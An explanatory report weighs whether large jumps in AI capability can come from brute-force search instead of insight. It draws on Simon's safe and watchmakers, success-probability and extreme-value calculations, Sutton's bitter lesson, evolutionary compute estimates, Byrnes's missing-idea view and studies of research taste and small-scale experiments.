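# Can dangerous jumps in AI capability come from brute-force search rather than insight?

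## What search, insight and a capability jump are

A capability jump happens when a new AI model or method does far more than the earlier trend suggested it would. Such a jump may require insight, meaning that somebody understands something new about how learning systems work. Or search may be enough, meaning that a person or program tries many variations and keeps whichever scores best, without finding out why it works. The answer affects how much warning anyone would get, because someone can have an idea in an afternoon with little hardware, while millions of trials take a lot of computing, which outsiders can at least in principle measure.

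### Two ends of one scale

Search means generating many candidates, testing each and keeping the best. The candidates might be settings for a training run, computer programs or attempted proofs. The search space is the set of candidates a search can produce, and the evaluator is the automatic test that scores each one. Brute-force search relies on trying many candidates, with little knowledge to guide which ones it tries. A thief who tries every combination on a padlock is doing brute-force search, and the test is whether the shackle opens.

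In this report, insight means an understanding of why something should work that picks it out before anyone has tried most of the alternatives. Psychologists use the word more narrowly. *Unveiling the Aha! moment* describes a solution that appears suddenly, with a feeling of pleasure and certainty, after the solver has hit a dead end and restructured the problem. In Wolfgang Köhler's theory of insight learning, as *Insights into conscious cognitive information processing* recounts it, such understanding can emerge without any prior trial and error. For AI, it matters whether an understanding of the problem, rather than luck, led the system to the right candidate early, not whether a feeling came with it.

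In practice, search and insight occur together. Long unproductive attempts often come before an insight, according to *Brain Activations and Functional Connectivity Patterns*, and those attempts are a kind of search. Search, in turn, nearly always starts from knowledge, if only because someone had to choose the search space. In *The Architecture of Complexity*, the economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon (1962) put both on a single scale, writing that all human problem solving involves only "varying mixtures of trial and error and selectivity". He thought the selectivity came from feedback on paths already tried and from past experience with similar problems. His account may not cover restructuring, where the solver switches to a different way of representing the problem. But it lets us ask how much selectivity a discovery needed and where that selectivity came from, which is more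 precise than asking whether the discovery came from search or insight.

Research taste, meaning skill at choosing which experiments are worth running, is selectivity of this sort. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave a rough measure of it by testing AI models on eight open-ended AI research tasks. The model under test only proposed experiments and interpreted the results. A second model, the same in every run, wrote and ran the code, with a budget of 40 hours on one H100, a widely used AI chip. Human experts worked under the same conditions, and the best human attempt on each task set the baseline. A model that reaches the baseline score with half the computing counts as having twice the taste. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, had 2.3 times the taste of the expert baseline (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37).

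So an improvement in taste can be equivalent to a certain amount of extra computing time on the same hardware, but this equivalence doesn't hold for extra hardware. Jaffe and Sherburn point out that a researcher with more time can use the result of each experiment to plan the next, whereas extra chips only let more experiments run at once.

### What more attempts buy

Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of all the others. Then n attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, and the chance of at least one success is

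1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If p is 1 in 10,000, a thousand attempts give about a 9.5% chance of at least one success, and ten thousand give about 63%. Ten thousand attempts produce one success on average, but success isn't certain because some runs of that length produce two or three and others none. The right-hand column below shows the same calculation for a searcher whose attempts are each ten times as likely to work.

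| Attempts | p = 1 in 10,000 | p = 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 63% |
| 10,000 | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% | practically 100% |

Each entry in the right-hand column matches the entry one row below it in the left-hand column. While successes are rare, the result depends almost entirely on the product n × p, so an insight that makes each attempt ten times as likely to succeed has about the same effect as a budget that buys ten times as many attempts. If the cost of computing falls faster than the cost of insight, people will buy more attempts.

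The formula assumes that attempts are independent, but attempts by one AI model rarely are, since the model tends to repeat its mistakes. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) proves that for correlated attempts the true chance of success is lower than the formula gives. The formula also assumes that p is above zero, but some problems are ones a model can't solve with any number of samples. Suppose the average success chance over a set of problems is 1 in 10,000, but half the problems have a chance of 1 in 5,000 and the other half have none. Ten thousand attempts at each problem would then solve about 43% of the set, instead of the 63% the formula predicts from the average, and more attempts could never raise the figure above 50%.

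Even if no problem is impossible, a mix of easy and hard ones slows progress, because the easy ones are solved early and the hard ones remain. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) gives each problem its own chance p of success per attempt and averages over the problems. If the set contains enough very hard problems, the unsolved share falls only as a power of the number of attempts k, in proportion to 1/k^α, where a small α means many problems with tiny p. Halving the unsolved share then takes 2^(1/α) times as many attempts. If α is 1/2, one halving takes 4 times as many attempts, two take 16 times as many and three take 64 times as many.

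All of this treats p as fixed during the search. Feedback, Simon's first source of selectivity, changes p along the way, so a search that learns from its failures can do much better than the formula predicts.

### When only the best result counts

In much research, success is a matter of degree rather than pass or fail. A new training method may be slightly better or much better than the old one, and the developer keeps the best one found. The result then depends on how the quality of candidates is distributed, especially how quickly very good ones become rare, which statisticians call the tail of the distribution.

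The normal distribution, or bell curve, has a thin tail. *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) gives the expected best of n normal draws as about (0.2069 ln(ln n) + 0.942)⁴ standard deviations above the average. That is 2.5 for 100 attempts, about 3.9 for 10,000 and about 4.9 for a million. The gains are so small because of the double logarithm. A researcher who understood enough to raise the average candidate by 1.4 standard deviations would do as well with 100 attempts as someone without that understanding would with 10,000.

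When the distribution of results has a heavy tail, the best result grows much faster with the number of attempts. The standard example is the Pareto distribution, in which the chance of a result above x falls as 1/x^β. The economist Charles Jones (2022) shows in *Recipes and Economic Growth* that the best of K draws from this distribution grows as K^(1/β). With β = 2, a hundred times as many attempts makes the best result about ten times larger. Measures of scientific output, such as citations, often have tails of roughly this shape.

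Jones shows that after K draws, the chance that the next one beats the record is about 1 in K, whether the distribution has thin or heavy tails. Records therefore become rare at the same rate in both cases, but their sizes differ. Under the Pareto distribution with β = 2, a new record is on average twice the old one, while under the normal distribution, after 10,000 attempts, it adds about a quarter of a standard deviation. So when tails are heavy, blind search will produce long stretches without improvement and sudden large gains, even if nobody's understanding changes.

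### Why blind search runs out

Most things worth finding are combinations of many choices, and the number of possible combinations grows exponentially with the number of choices. A design with 50 choices and 10 options for each has 10⁵⁰ possible versions. A computer that tested a billion of them every second would need 10⁴¹ seconds, and the universe is less than 10¹⁸ seconds old. No plausible growth in computing power would make it possible to test them all. Most combinations are also no good. Jones repeats a question attributed to the economist George Akerlof, who asked whether most possible combinations aren't "like chicken ice cream".

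Simon used a safe to illustrate the solution. Its lock has ten dials with a hundred settings each, which makes 100¹⁰ combinations, so a burglar trying them blindly would need about fifty billion billion tries on average to open it. If the safe is faulty and each dial clicks at its correct setting, he can set the dials one at a time and needs only about 500 tries in all. He understands locks no better than before, but the clicks let him detect and keep partial successes. In the same way, the 50-choice design can be found in at most 500 tests if the evaluator can score each choice separately.

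Keeping partial results matters as much as detecting them. Simon's other illustration describes two watchmakers who build watches of a thousand parts and are often interrupted by phone calls. One loses the whole unfinished watch at every interruption. The other builds in stable units of ten parts and loses only the unit he is working on. If each part carries a 1% chance of interruption, the first watchmaker takes about four thousand times as long per watch as the second.

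The faulty safe is an easy case for search because the right setting of one dial doesn't depend on the others. When choices interact, improving one part can lead away from the best overall design, and a design may show no merit until nearly all of it is right. Someone then has to find a way to divide the problem so that partial scores measure progress. The insight is often in this work of designing the search space and the evaluator, before the search begins.

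### What counts as a jump

*Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, by AI Impacts, a research group that studied the history of many technologies, measures a jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. In its example, a technology at 600 units has been gaining two units a year, and five years later a new development takes it to 800. The 200-unit gain would have taken 100 years at the earlier rate but happened in five, so the jump is 95 years. AI Impacts calls a jump substantial if it is at least ten years and large if it is at least a hundred. It calls a jump "robust" only if it clearly departs from a well-established trend, because a point that misses a line through sparse or noisy data is unsurprising.

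Whether an advance counts as a jump depends heavily on what one measures. Narrow measures often go from zero to something, and AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* notes that any measure that does so, such as the number of scooters of a certain brand in the world, has made infinitely many years of progress in one step.

A recent AI case shows the same dependence. In April 2026 Anthropic released its model Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, citing a leap in its hacking skills. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, combined about fifteen tests into an index, mostly tests of the ability to turn a known software flaw into a working attack. The model scored about seven months ahead of trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. Seven months is tiny by the standards of AI Impacts, but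 the trend was steep. The evidence on finding new flaws was less clear. Serious flaws on record at 21 organisations were 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic's programme included up to $100 million of credits for running the model, and Epoch AI could not rule out that earlier models would have found the same flaws with the same spending. In the formula's terms, n had certainly risen, but nobody could say how much p had risen.

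People arguing about jumps also tend to treat sudden, dangerous and unforeseen as the same thing. A sudden leap in skill at a board game is not dangerous, and a skill that improves steadily can eventually become good enough to do damage. In *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, the podcast host Rob Wiblin argued that straight lines on graphs do not preclude huge jumps in practical impact. He added that people had perhaps not been paying attention to AI and hacking, and that Mythos alerted them to a trend already under way. If so, the capability was unforeseen but not sudden.

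The table of attempts above also shows how a steadily growing budget can produce what looks like a sudden jump. If a developer's budget grows tenfold every year while p stays at 1 in 10,000, the chance of success on a given hard task goes from 1% to 9.5% to 63% to near certainty. Someone who checks only whether the task is solved sees two failures and then a breakthrough, though they could have predicted its date to within a year or so by tracking the budget and p.

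### Training compute and experimental compute

The budget in these arguments is computation, measured in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations on a computer. Training compute is the total used to train one model. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and finds that training compute for leading language models has grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020. Legal compute thresholds are generally based on training compute.

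Experimental compute is used for trial runs and tests that never become part of a released model. Developers use it for search, and much of the result is algorithmic progress, meaning methods that reach the same capability with less training compute. Companies seldom disclose how much experimental compute they use, but *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) gives a partial estimate for three of them. The final training runs of released models accounted for 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research and development compute in 2024, and for 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, both Chinese companies, over slightly later periods. The remainder includes the generation of artificial training data as well as experiments. Chips are idle more often during experiments than during final runs, so final runs probably account for a somewhat larger share of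 FLOP than of spending.

A single experiment can use far less compute than training the model it is meant to improve. A *TasteVal* attempt has a 40-hour budget, which is about 1.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP at the chip's top speed of about 10¹⁵ FLOP a second. Training Grok 4 took over three million times as much. Developers often have to run a larger test to learn whether a method that wins at small scale still wins at large scale.

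### Three views

One view is that search, given enough compute and a reliable evaluator, will find whatever insight would have found, so capabilities can jump without anyone understanding why. A second view is that insight limits progress, because the spaces worth searching are so large that people need to know where to look and how to score the results. On this view, extra compute mostly exploits ideas people already have. A third view is that jumps are rare because technologies nearly always advance by many modest steps, whether through trial and error or through thought.

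## The view that enough attempts are sufficient

People who think that attempts are enough usually begin with the history of AI. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, concluded from 70 years of research that general methods able to use ever more computation have beaten methods built on human understanding, "and by a large margin". He attributed this to the falling price of computing. Researchers with a fixed amount of computing can do little to improve a system except add knowledge of the problem. But over slightly longer than a typical research project, Sutton argued, far more computing becomes available, and methods that can use it overtake those that can't.

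### The bitter lesson

Sutton's evidence comes from fields where researchers tried both approaches. The computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on deep search through possible moves, to the dismay of people who had spent years encoding what strong players understand. About twenty years later, Go programs succeeded by combining search with learning from games against themselves. In speech recognition, statistical models that did much more computation beat systems built on knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract. Computer vision followed the same pattern. Sutton says that in each field the built-in knowledge helped at first and pleased the researchers, but progress then levelled off.

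In *Reflections on 2025*, Albanie describes spending months at Oxford designing neural networks with clever assumptions about images built into their structure. In early 2021, a simple system trained with vastly more compute "obliterated" his approach, and he walked around a park all afternoon in shock. He later found that the roboticist Hans Moravec had written an essay in 1976 on the role of raw computing power in intelligence.

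These cases are better evidence than a list of successful searches would be, because they compare two approaches to the same problem. But all of Sutton's examples come from fields where results can be tested quickly and reliably. A game has a winner, and a transcript can be checked against what was said. The examples give little guidance about fields where nobody can score a candidate quickly.

Sutton's claim also falls short of the view that enough attempts are sufficient. He was writing about what researchers should build into an AI system, which leaves open how they come up with general methods. In his account of speech recognition, the statistical approach won once computing was plentiful "and a means was found to put it to good use". Finding such a means may have taken insight. The winning methods also kept some human knowledge. Sutton notes that modern vision networks still use convolution,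 which applies the same small filter across an image. *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Ajeya Cotra, 2020) mentions that Deep Blue, the 1997 chess computer, judged positions with a formula whose general form people had written, and set the weights by analysing thousands of master games.

Sutton has since qualified how the lesson applies to language models. In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he agreed that these models use massive computation, but pointed out that they also absorb a great deal of human knowledge from their training text. He expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them eventually, which would make language models another example of a knowledge-heavy method that lost. So he still holds the general claim but doesn't accept today's most successful systems as clean evidence for it.

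### The argument from evolution

A more general argument starts from the fact that natural selection produced human intelligence without understanding. Mutations arise whether or not they will be useful, and the only test is survival and reproduction. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) examines versions of this argument by Moravec and the philosopher David Chalmers. Moravec drew a comparison with flight, where birds, bats and insects had shown that heavy things could fly long before anyone built an aeroplane.

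Shulman and Bostrom distinguish two arguments. The first is that evolution's success in producing intelligence suggests the problem isn't extremely hard, so engineers will probably solve it somehow, perhaps through insight. The second is that computers could repeat the search by running an artificial version of evolution until it produces intelligence. Only the second argument directly supports the view that enough attempts are sufficient, and it depends on how much computation evolution's original search took.

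Cotra, then a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, estimated in 2020 how much computation animals' nervous systems had done over evolutionary history, as part of a forecast of when AI would transform the economy. Animals with neurons appeared roughly 600 million years ago, or about 10¹⁶ seconds ago. She assumed that about 10²¹ animals were alive at any moment and that the average one had a nervous system like a nematode worm's, doing about 10,000 FLOP a second. Together they would have done about 10²⁵ FLOP a second, or about 10⁴¹ FLOP over the period.

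At that rate, training Grok 4 took as much computation as 50 seconds of evolution. Matching evolution's total of 10⁴¹ FLOP would take 200 trillion such training runs. If training compute kept growing fivefold a year, a single run would reach that total a little over twenty years after Grok 4. But training runs would become unaffordable long before then unless computing also became enormously cheaper.

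The estimate is very rough. Shulman and Bostrom had earlier counted neurons instead of animals and arrived at 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ operations a second for a year, or about 3 × 10³⁸ to 3 × 10⁵¹ operations in total. The range is so wide mainly because nobody knows how much detail a simulated neuron needs. Their figures also exclude the computation needed to simulate bodies and surroundings.

Cotra thought that AI would probably need much less computation than evolution used. She gave a 10% probability to its needing about as much and 80% to its needing less. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective on the blog Astral Codex Ten, many of her assumptions held up well, but her central date in the 2050s no longer seems plausible.

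She expected less computation to be needed partly because of AlphaStar, a system that played the video game StarCraft II. Its training took about 10²³ FLOP, which is less computation than one second of evolution. If AI training were as inefficient as natural selection, AlphaStar should have been about as capable as the first tiny jellyfish-like animals with neurons.

Part of the explanation is that evolution was wasteful. Shulman and Bostrom point out that it kept producing mutations that had always been lethal, and that much of its selection went into things like the contest between immune systems and parasites. A programmer could leave all that out, though Shulman and Bostrom couldn't say whether this would save 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. Modern training also has an advantage over evolution because it calculates whether raising or lowering each of a network's billions of adjustable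 numbers would reduce the error, which in Simon's example of the safe is like hearing a faint click from every dial at once.

So evolution is good evidence that understanding isn't strictly necessary, but it doesn't strongly support the claim that brute force is practical. People made AI practical to build by making the search more selective. A defender of the view can answer that any future search can start from the more selective methods we already have.

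### Whether the Earth was lucky

Even the claim that evolution shows intelligence to be reachable has a weakness, because our own existence may be no evidence of how hard the search was. Whether intelligence evolves on most planets with life or on only 1 in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ of them, everyone who asks how often it evolves lives on a planet where it did. Shulman and Bostrom call this an observation selection effect.

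Whether evolution's success on Earth tells us anything about how easily intelligence evolves depends on an unsettled question in probability. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, people should reason as if they were a random member of some group of observers, such as all evolved intelligent beings. All of these come from planets where evolution succeeded, so the fact that it succeeded here doesn't favour either the hypothesis that evolving intelligence is easy or the hypothesis that it is hard. The Self-Indication Assumption adds that people should favour hypotheses on which more observers exist. Easy evolution would produce vastly more observers, so this assumption favours it by a factor of up to 10¹⁰⁰⁰, which would outweigh almost any evidence against it. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that many people will find this objectionable, since it draws such a strong conclusion about biology from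 almost no biological facts.

They therefore also look for evidence that the selection effect can't explain. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago, yet octopuses still evolved large nervous systems, good memories and tool use. Crows and elephants also became highly intelligent on separate branches. Observers will always find that intelligence evolved in their own lineage, but they won't necessarily find it in others. This suggests that getting from simple nervous systems to fairly complex minds didn't take extraordinary luck. The evidence doesn't cover the origin of nervous systems, which happened only once, or the last stretch to human-level intelligence.

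The timing of evolution is further evidence for this view. Suppose evolution had to pass n "hard steps", each so improbable that it would normally take longer than the Earth stays habitable. The chance of passing all of them within a time t is then proportional to tⁿ, so if n is large, most planets that succeed do so just before time runs out. The Earth may stay habitable for about 5.5 billion years, of which about 1.1 billion remain, so humans appeared 80% of the way through. The economist Robin Hanson calculated that with seven hard steps, only 0.8⁷, or 21%, of successful planets would succeed that early. With a hundred hard steps, about 2 in 10 billion successful planets would.

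Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the selection effect doesn't severely weaken the evolutionary argument. That seems right for the period after the first nervous systems. But the timing evidence limits only how many hard steps there were, and puts almost no limit on how hard each one was. A single step with odds of one in a trillion would leave the same record as one with odds of one in a hundred. This matters for Cotra's figure, which is the computation used by one attempt that happened to succeed. If a planet like the Earth had only a 1 in 1,000 chance of succeeding, repeating the search until it succeeded would take about 10⁴⁴ FLOP on average.

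### Methods that nobody could explain

Deep learning offers examples on a smaller scale, since many of its advances came from trying things whose success nobody could explain. The one people quote most often is from *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020), by Noam Shazeer, then at Google. The transformer is the network design behind nearly all large language models. Part of each layer multiplies its input by a grid of learned numbers, applies a simple function and multiplies by a second grid. Shazeer replaced the first multiplication with two parallel ones. He applied the function to one result and then multiplied the two results together, number by number, so that one acts as a gate on the other. For an input x, the layer computes

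(σ(xW₁) ⊗ xW₂)W₃,

where the W's are grids of learned numbers, σ is the simple function and ⊗ is the number-by-number multiplication.

The new layers performed better. Shazeer offered no explanation and wrote that "we attribute their success, as all else, to divine benevolence". *Dependency-Aware Semi-Structured Sparsity of GLU Variants in Large Language Models* (2024) reported that one of his variants, SwiGLU, was the most widely used in recent language models. Six years after Shazeer's paper, *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) still described the theoretical reasons for the improvement as poorly understood and set out to find some. In the meantime, thousands of engineers had used the layers without needing to know why they worked.

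This was hardly brute force, though. Shazeer's main comparison covered eight designs. Gates had been part of neural networks since the 1990s, other researchers had introduced this particular kind of gate a few years earlier, and Shazeer was one of the inventors of the transformer. The remark about divine benevolence is evidence only that he had no theory of why his layers should work better. He still used his expertise to choose which designs to try. Someone who generated layer designs at random could have tried thousands without finding anything useful.

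Defenders of the view can reasonably reply that the expert's judgement came from trial and error too. Researchers develop research taste by watching many experiments fail, and an AI system that ran enough experiments might develop it in the same way. But then success depends on more than the number of attempts, because it also matters how much the system learns from each one and whether what it learns carries over to problems unlike those it has seen.

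Harry Law, a historian of science and former Google DeepMind researcher who writes the newsletter *Learning From Examples*, generalizes from this kind of history. In *Theory-Free Takeoff* (2026), subtitled "When you're building god, you don't need science," he argues that AI advances through trial and error instead of scientific revolutions. A takeoff is a rapid, self-reinforcing rise in AI capability, so if Law is right, anyone waiting for a theoretical breakthrough as the warning sign could wait too long. Technology has run well ahead of theory before. Thomas Newcomen's steam engine was pumping water out of mines in 1712, more than a century before Sadi Carnot's work on the theory of heat engines.

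There may never be a theory of how AI works. In *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?*, the computer scientist Stephen Wolfram compares machine learning to biological evolution and doesn't expect it to have a traditional, mathematical science. If he is right, developers will have to keep experimenting, but they can use regularities they have already found. Scaling laws, for example, predict how performance changes with model size and the amount of data. Developers can use these laws to decide which training run is worth paying for, even if nobody knows why the laws hold.

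Kelly (2026), in *Without a theory of intelligence*, adds that new tools often come before understanding, and expects AI to help explain the mind as the microscope helped explain disease. He writes that germ theory followed quickly from the microscope. In fact, people saw microbes in the 1670s but for two hundred years didn't know what to test with the microscope, and most doctors accepted germ theory only in the late nineteenth century.

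### Edison's filaments and Weitzman's combinations

Thomas Edison's light bulb was the standard example of discovery by persistence long before deep learning. Edison recalled testing at least 6,000 plant materials for a long-lasting filament, and in 1880 he settled on carbonised bamboo.

Edison, however, had worked out what kind of filament he needed before most of those tests. The historian Thomas Hughes describes in *Networks of Power* (1983) how Edison combined the physics of circuits with the price of copper. A filament with high electrical resistance needs less current, so thinner and cheaper wires can supply it. That calculation ruled out the low-resistance lamps that other inventors were working on. Testing one plant fibre after another made sense only after he had done it.

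The inventor Nikola Tesla, who had worked for Edison, told *The New York Times* in 1931 that a little theory and calculation would have saved Edison 90% of the labour. If Tesla was right, theory would have made each attempt ten times as likely to succeed, but Edison had the money and staff to run more tests instead. People who believe in search can accept Tesla's criticism and still point out that Edison's tests produced a lamp.

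Edison's later search for rubber is harder to reconcile with this view. From 1927 he looked for a plant that could supply the United States with rubber in an emergency. His team tested about 17,000 plant samples, nearly three times as many as he remembered testing for the lamp, and chose goldenrod, which never became a commercial source of rubber. Far fewer people know this story, and arguments from famous discoveries tend to miss failures like it. If a hundred laboratories each run a search with a 10% chance of success, about ten will succeed. A history that covers only those ten will make search seem to work almost every time.

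In AI research, too, failures are harder to see than successes. According to *Bitter lesson*, Wikipedia's article on Sutton's essay, a study of twenty years of papers from a leading computer vision conference found strong support for his principles. But conference proceedings contain only accepted papers, and few researchers write up large failed experiments. Companies also seldom say how much of their experimental compute goes to failures, so outsiders can't work out how many attempts a successful idea takes.

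The economist Martin Weitzman put the older argument in mathematical form in *Recombinant Growth* (1998). In his model, researchers make new ideas by combining pairs of existing ones, much as plant breeders cross varieties. With N ideas there are N(N − 1)/2 possible pairs, so 100 ideas give 4,950. If 1% of the pairs are useful, the first round adds about 50 new ideas. Researchers can then pair these with each other and with the old ones, which gives 6,225 untried pairs. If the success rate stays at 1%, the stock of ideas grows from 100 to about 150, 212, 324 and 624 over four rounds, and the fifth round has about 142,000 new pairs to test.

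Possible combinations therefore soon outnumber those that anyone can examine. Weitzman concluded that the limit on growth may lie in the capacity to turn promising combinations into usable ideas rather than in the supply of combinations. This is probably the best economic reason to expect a lot from AI search, since an AI system that can write and run its own experiments adds the capacity that is scarce in Weitzman's model. But the success rate in the model depends on how much researchers spend on developing each combination. If a developer uses cheap AI labour to try a hundred times as many pairs with the same computing budget for tests, each pair gets only a hundredth of the computing, and the developer may miss good ideas that work only at a larger scale.

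## The view that insight is the limit

Making more attempts stops helping when each test is very expensive, or when nobody has thought of the right kind of thing to test. Progress then depends on someone knowing what to try. Some people who think insight is the limit believe AI lacks one big idea. Others believe ideas are plentiful but research taste is scarce.

### A missing idea

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued in June 2025 that the most powerful AI will use a different kind of learning than today's language models do. He starts by noting that groups of people can found a company and grow it to a billion dollars in annual revenue without outside help, which AI systems can't do. Byrnes doesn't expect more data, compute or training of the current kind to change this, though he states this as a belief without arguing for it.

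The human brain shows that some algorithm can invent farming, science and rockets. Byrnes thinks human intelligence comes mostly from the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, and that the cortex is roughly one learning algorithm repeated across 100 million similar units. The design can't be very complicated, because it has to fit into a genome of about 25,000 genes that also specifies the rest of the body. Neuroscientists have dozens of conflicting theories of how the cortex works. Byrnes concludes that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that nobody has found yet.

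He also expects it to need very little compute. He guesses that a human-level system of this kind could run on a single gaming graphics card, and that training one would take less than a thousandth of the compute that language models needed in 2022. GPT-4, which OpenAI trained mostly in that year, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A thousandth of that is 2 × 10²² FLOP, or 1/25,000 of what Grok 4 took. Ten H100 chips running at top speed could do that much computation in a little over three weeks.

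Byrnes's last step is to argue that a brain-like system could pass human level with little extra work. Language models reached near-human skill quickly because they imitate human text. A brain-like system would have to get there through its own learning, as the program AlphaZero did when it learned Go and chess by playing against itself, and he argues that the same learning could take it further. He guesses that 0 to 30 person-years of research would separate the first impressive version from superintelligence, meaning AI that works things out much better and faster than people in nearly every field. So most of the work would be over before outsiders noticed anything. He tends to say that the new kind of AI is probably 5 to 25 years away. He later returned to the subject in *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff*.

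If Byrnes is right, insight is a more dangerous route to a capability jump than search, because it would leave far fewer traces. He expects the missing idea to come from researchers who experiment with toy models and publish their results. He thinks that once the idea was public, tens of thousands of groups could train a system based on it, and that knowing where the big data centres are would help governments only a little.

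### Why nobody has found it yet

The obvious objection is that companies are spending billions on AI, so if a far better method existed, somebody would already have found it. Byrnes associates this argument with the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. He concedes that very profitable technologies seldom have sudden breakthroughs that could have come many years earlier, but he gives some examples, including wheels on suitcases and Bitcoin. He also pointed to the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had not proved despite a million-dollar prize. A proof can be short and elegant and still take a very long time to find. (A proof produced with AI finally settled the hypothesis in November 2026. This makes it harder to share Byrnes's expectation that language models will only ever be a helpful tool in the search for the missing idea.)

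His best reply is that the cortex proves that important things about learning remain to be discovered. This answers the claim that no better method exists, but it doesn't show that a better method is easy to find. The size of the genome limits how long the recipe can be, but even a short recipe can be very hard to find, like the twenty-digit combination of Simon's safe.

It is also unclear how new the missing idea would have to be. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* describes the history of AI as a family tree, from the neural networks of the 1950s through deep learning around 2010 to the transformer in 2017. The brain is itself a neural network, so a new kind of AI would very likely branch off after neural networks, and probably after deep learning too, making it a cousin of today's models. Some of the people looking for it are well funded. The news outlet Transformer, in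 *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, describes the approach of Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist. His systems predict a compressed, abstract version of their data instead of every word or pixel.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, doubts that the breakthrough would be sudden even if an important idea is missing. He expects a weaker version of the method to come first, and companies to run it on huge clusters and combine it with language models. Someone would then automate large parts of AI research on a big cluster more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card. He notes that chess and Go programs took many years to pass through the range of human skill. He estimated from the training record of AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor, that going from a skilled human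 level to far beyond the best player would take 30 to 300 times as much compute.

Another participant in the same discussion argued that because evolution works in small steps, each part of the brain's algorithm must have been useful when it appeared, so people who copy it should see gradual gains. But they may not copy the parts in the order evolution added them. As someone else replied, a person who copies a modern steam engine piece by piece may have nothing that runs until the last piece is in place.

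Greenblatt seems right that a company with a very large cluster would try a promising half-finished method at scale. But somebody first has to recognise that the method is promising, and Byrnes expects it to look like an obscure research topic until shortly before it works. Byrnes's view is hard to test in advance because, if he is right, there will be few warning signs.

### Choosing twenty large runs

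Research taste could limit progress even if no key idea is missing. Thane Ruthenis, a writer on AI, argues that progress depends on taste because methods that work in small models often fail in large ones, and a wrong choice can waste a training run that costs millions of dollars. So a lab that ran ten times as many small experiments would not progress ten times as fast. He cites a 2017 claim by Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, that 95% of progress comes from being able to run big experiments quickly, though another commenter asked whether Sutskever still believes it.

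Suppose a developer has enough compute for 20 large runs to test new ideas, and 2% of the candidate ideas work at full size. If the developer picks 20 at random, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. If a researcher picks 20 ideas that each have a 10% chance of working, the chance rises to 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. A developer picking at random would need 104 large runs to do as well.

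In practice, developers test ideas on small models first, so how much taste matters depends on how reliable those tests are. If 20 of 1,000 ideas work, a fairly good test might pass 80% of the working ideas and 20% of the others, leaving 16 working ideas among 212. A poor test might pass 50% of the working ideas and 40% of the others, leaving 10 among 402.

| How the developer picks 20 ideas | Share that work | Chance of at least one success |
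|---|---|---|
| At random | 2% | 33% |
| From those that pass a poor small test | 2.5% | 40% |
| From those that pass a fairly good small test | 7.5% | 79% |
| By a researcher's taste | 10% | 88% |

All the numbers are invented, but they illustrate how much the argument depends on the quality of the small test. Brute force on low-compute models gets most of the benefit of taste if the test is fairly good, and almost none if it is poor.

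### Why small tests mislead

*Small Initialization Matters for Large Language Models* (2026) describes an idea whose benefit shrank as models grew. A network's parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, start at random values. Smaller starting values reduced the error measure by about 0.05 in a model with 0.1 billion parameters, but by only 0.003 in one with 1.5 billion. A developer who looked only at the scores would probably have dropped the idea. The researchers looked for the cause and found that two standard features of the network were suppressing the effect. Removing both restored the gain. So a small test can be misleading about an idea that would work at full size, and in this case recovering the gain required understanding why it had shrunk.

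Other failures come from careless testing. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained models of 4 to 34 million parameters and tried to predict the performance of models with up to 268 million. At each size, they tried different combinations of the settings chosen before training, such as how fast the model learns. With 4 or 16 combinations, they saw no usable pattern. With 64, the pattern was visible but imprecise, and it gave accurate predictions only with 256.

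Small models were much more sensitive to their settings than large ones. About 8% of random settings came close to the best result at 4 million parameters, compared with 28% at 134 million. A researcher who tests a new idea on a small model with only a few settings may therefore be measuring mostly the effect of the settings, not the idea. The smallest models train in under an hour on one chip, so 256 trials take less than eleven days on that chip. Some of the apparent need for research taste may be a need for more thorough search, which takes little compute at this scale.

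Lourie and colleagues then ran thorough small experiments on where to put a transformer's normalization layers, which keep the numbers passing through the network in a steady range. They got a clear answer to a question that had taken the field years to settle. But they warn that small errors grow when one extrapolates to larger sizes, and their largest model was tiny by the standards of leading developers.

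### Measuring taste

*TastyBench* was an early attempt to measure whether AI models can tell good research projects from bad ones. It started with 200 papers from early 2024 on reinforcement learning for language models, each with at least 20 citations. It kept the 38 that proposed better training algorithms for mathematics, coding and reasoning, and ranked them by how quickly they gathered citations over their first 15 months. One language model reduced each abstract to its core idea, without the results. A second model then compared the ideas in pairs and recommended one from each. *TastyBench* turned these choices into a ranking, using the Elo system from chess, and checked how well it correlated with the ranking by citations.

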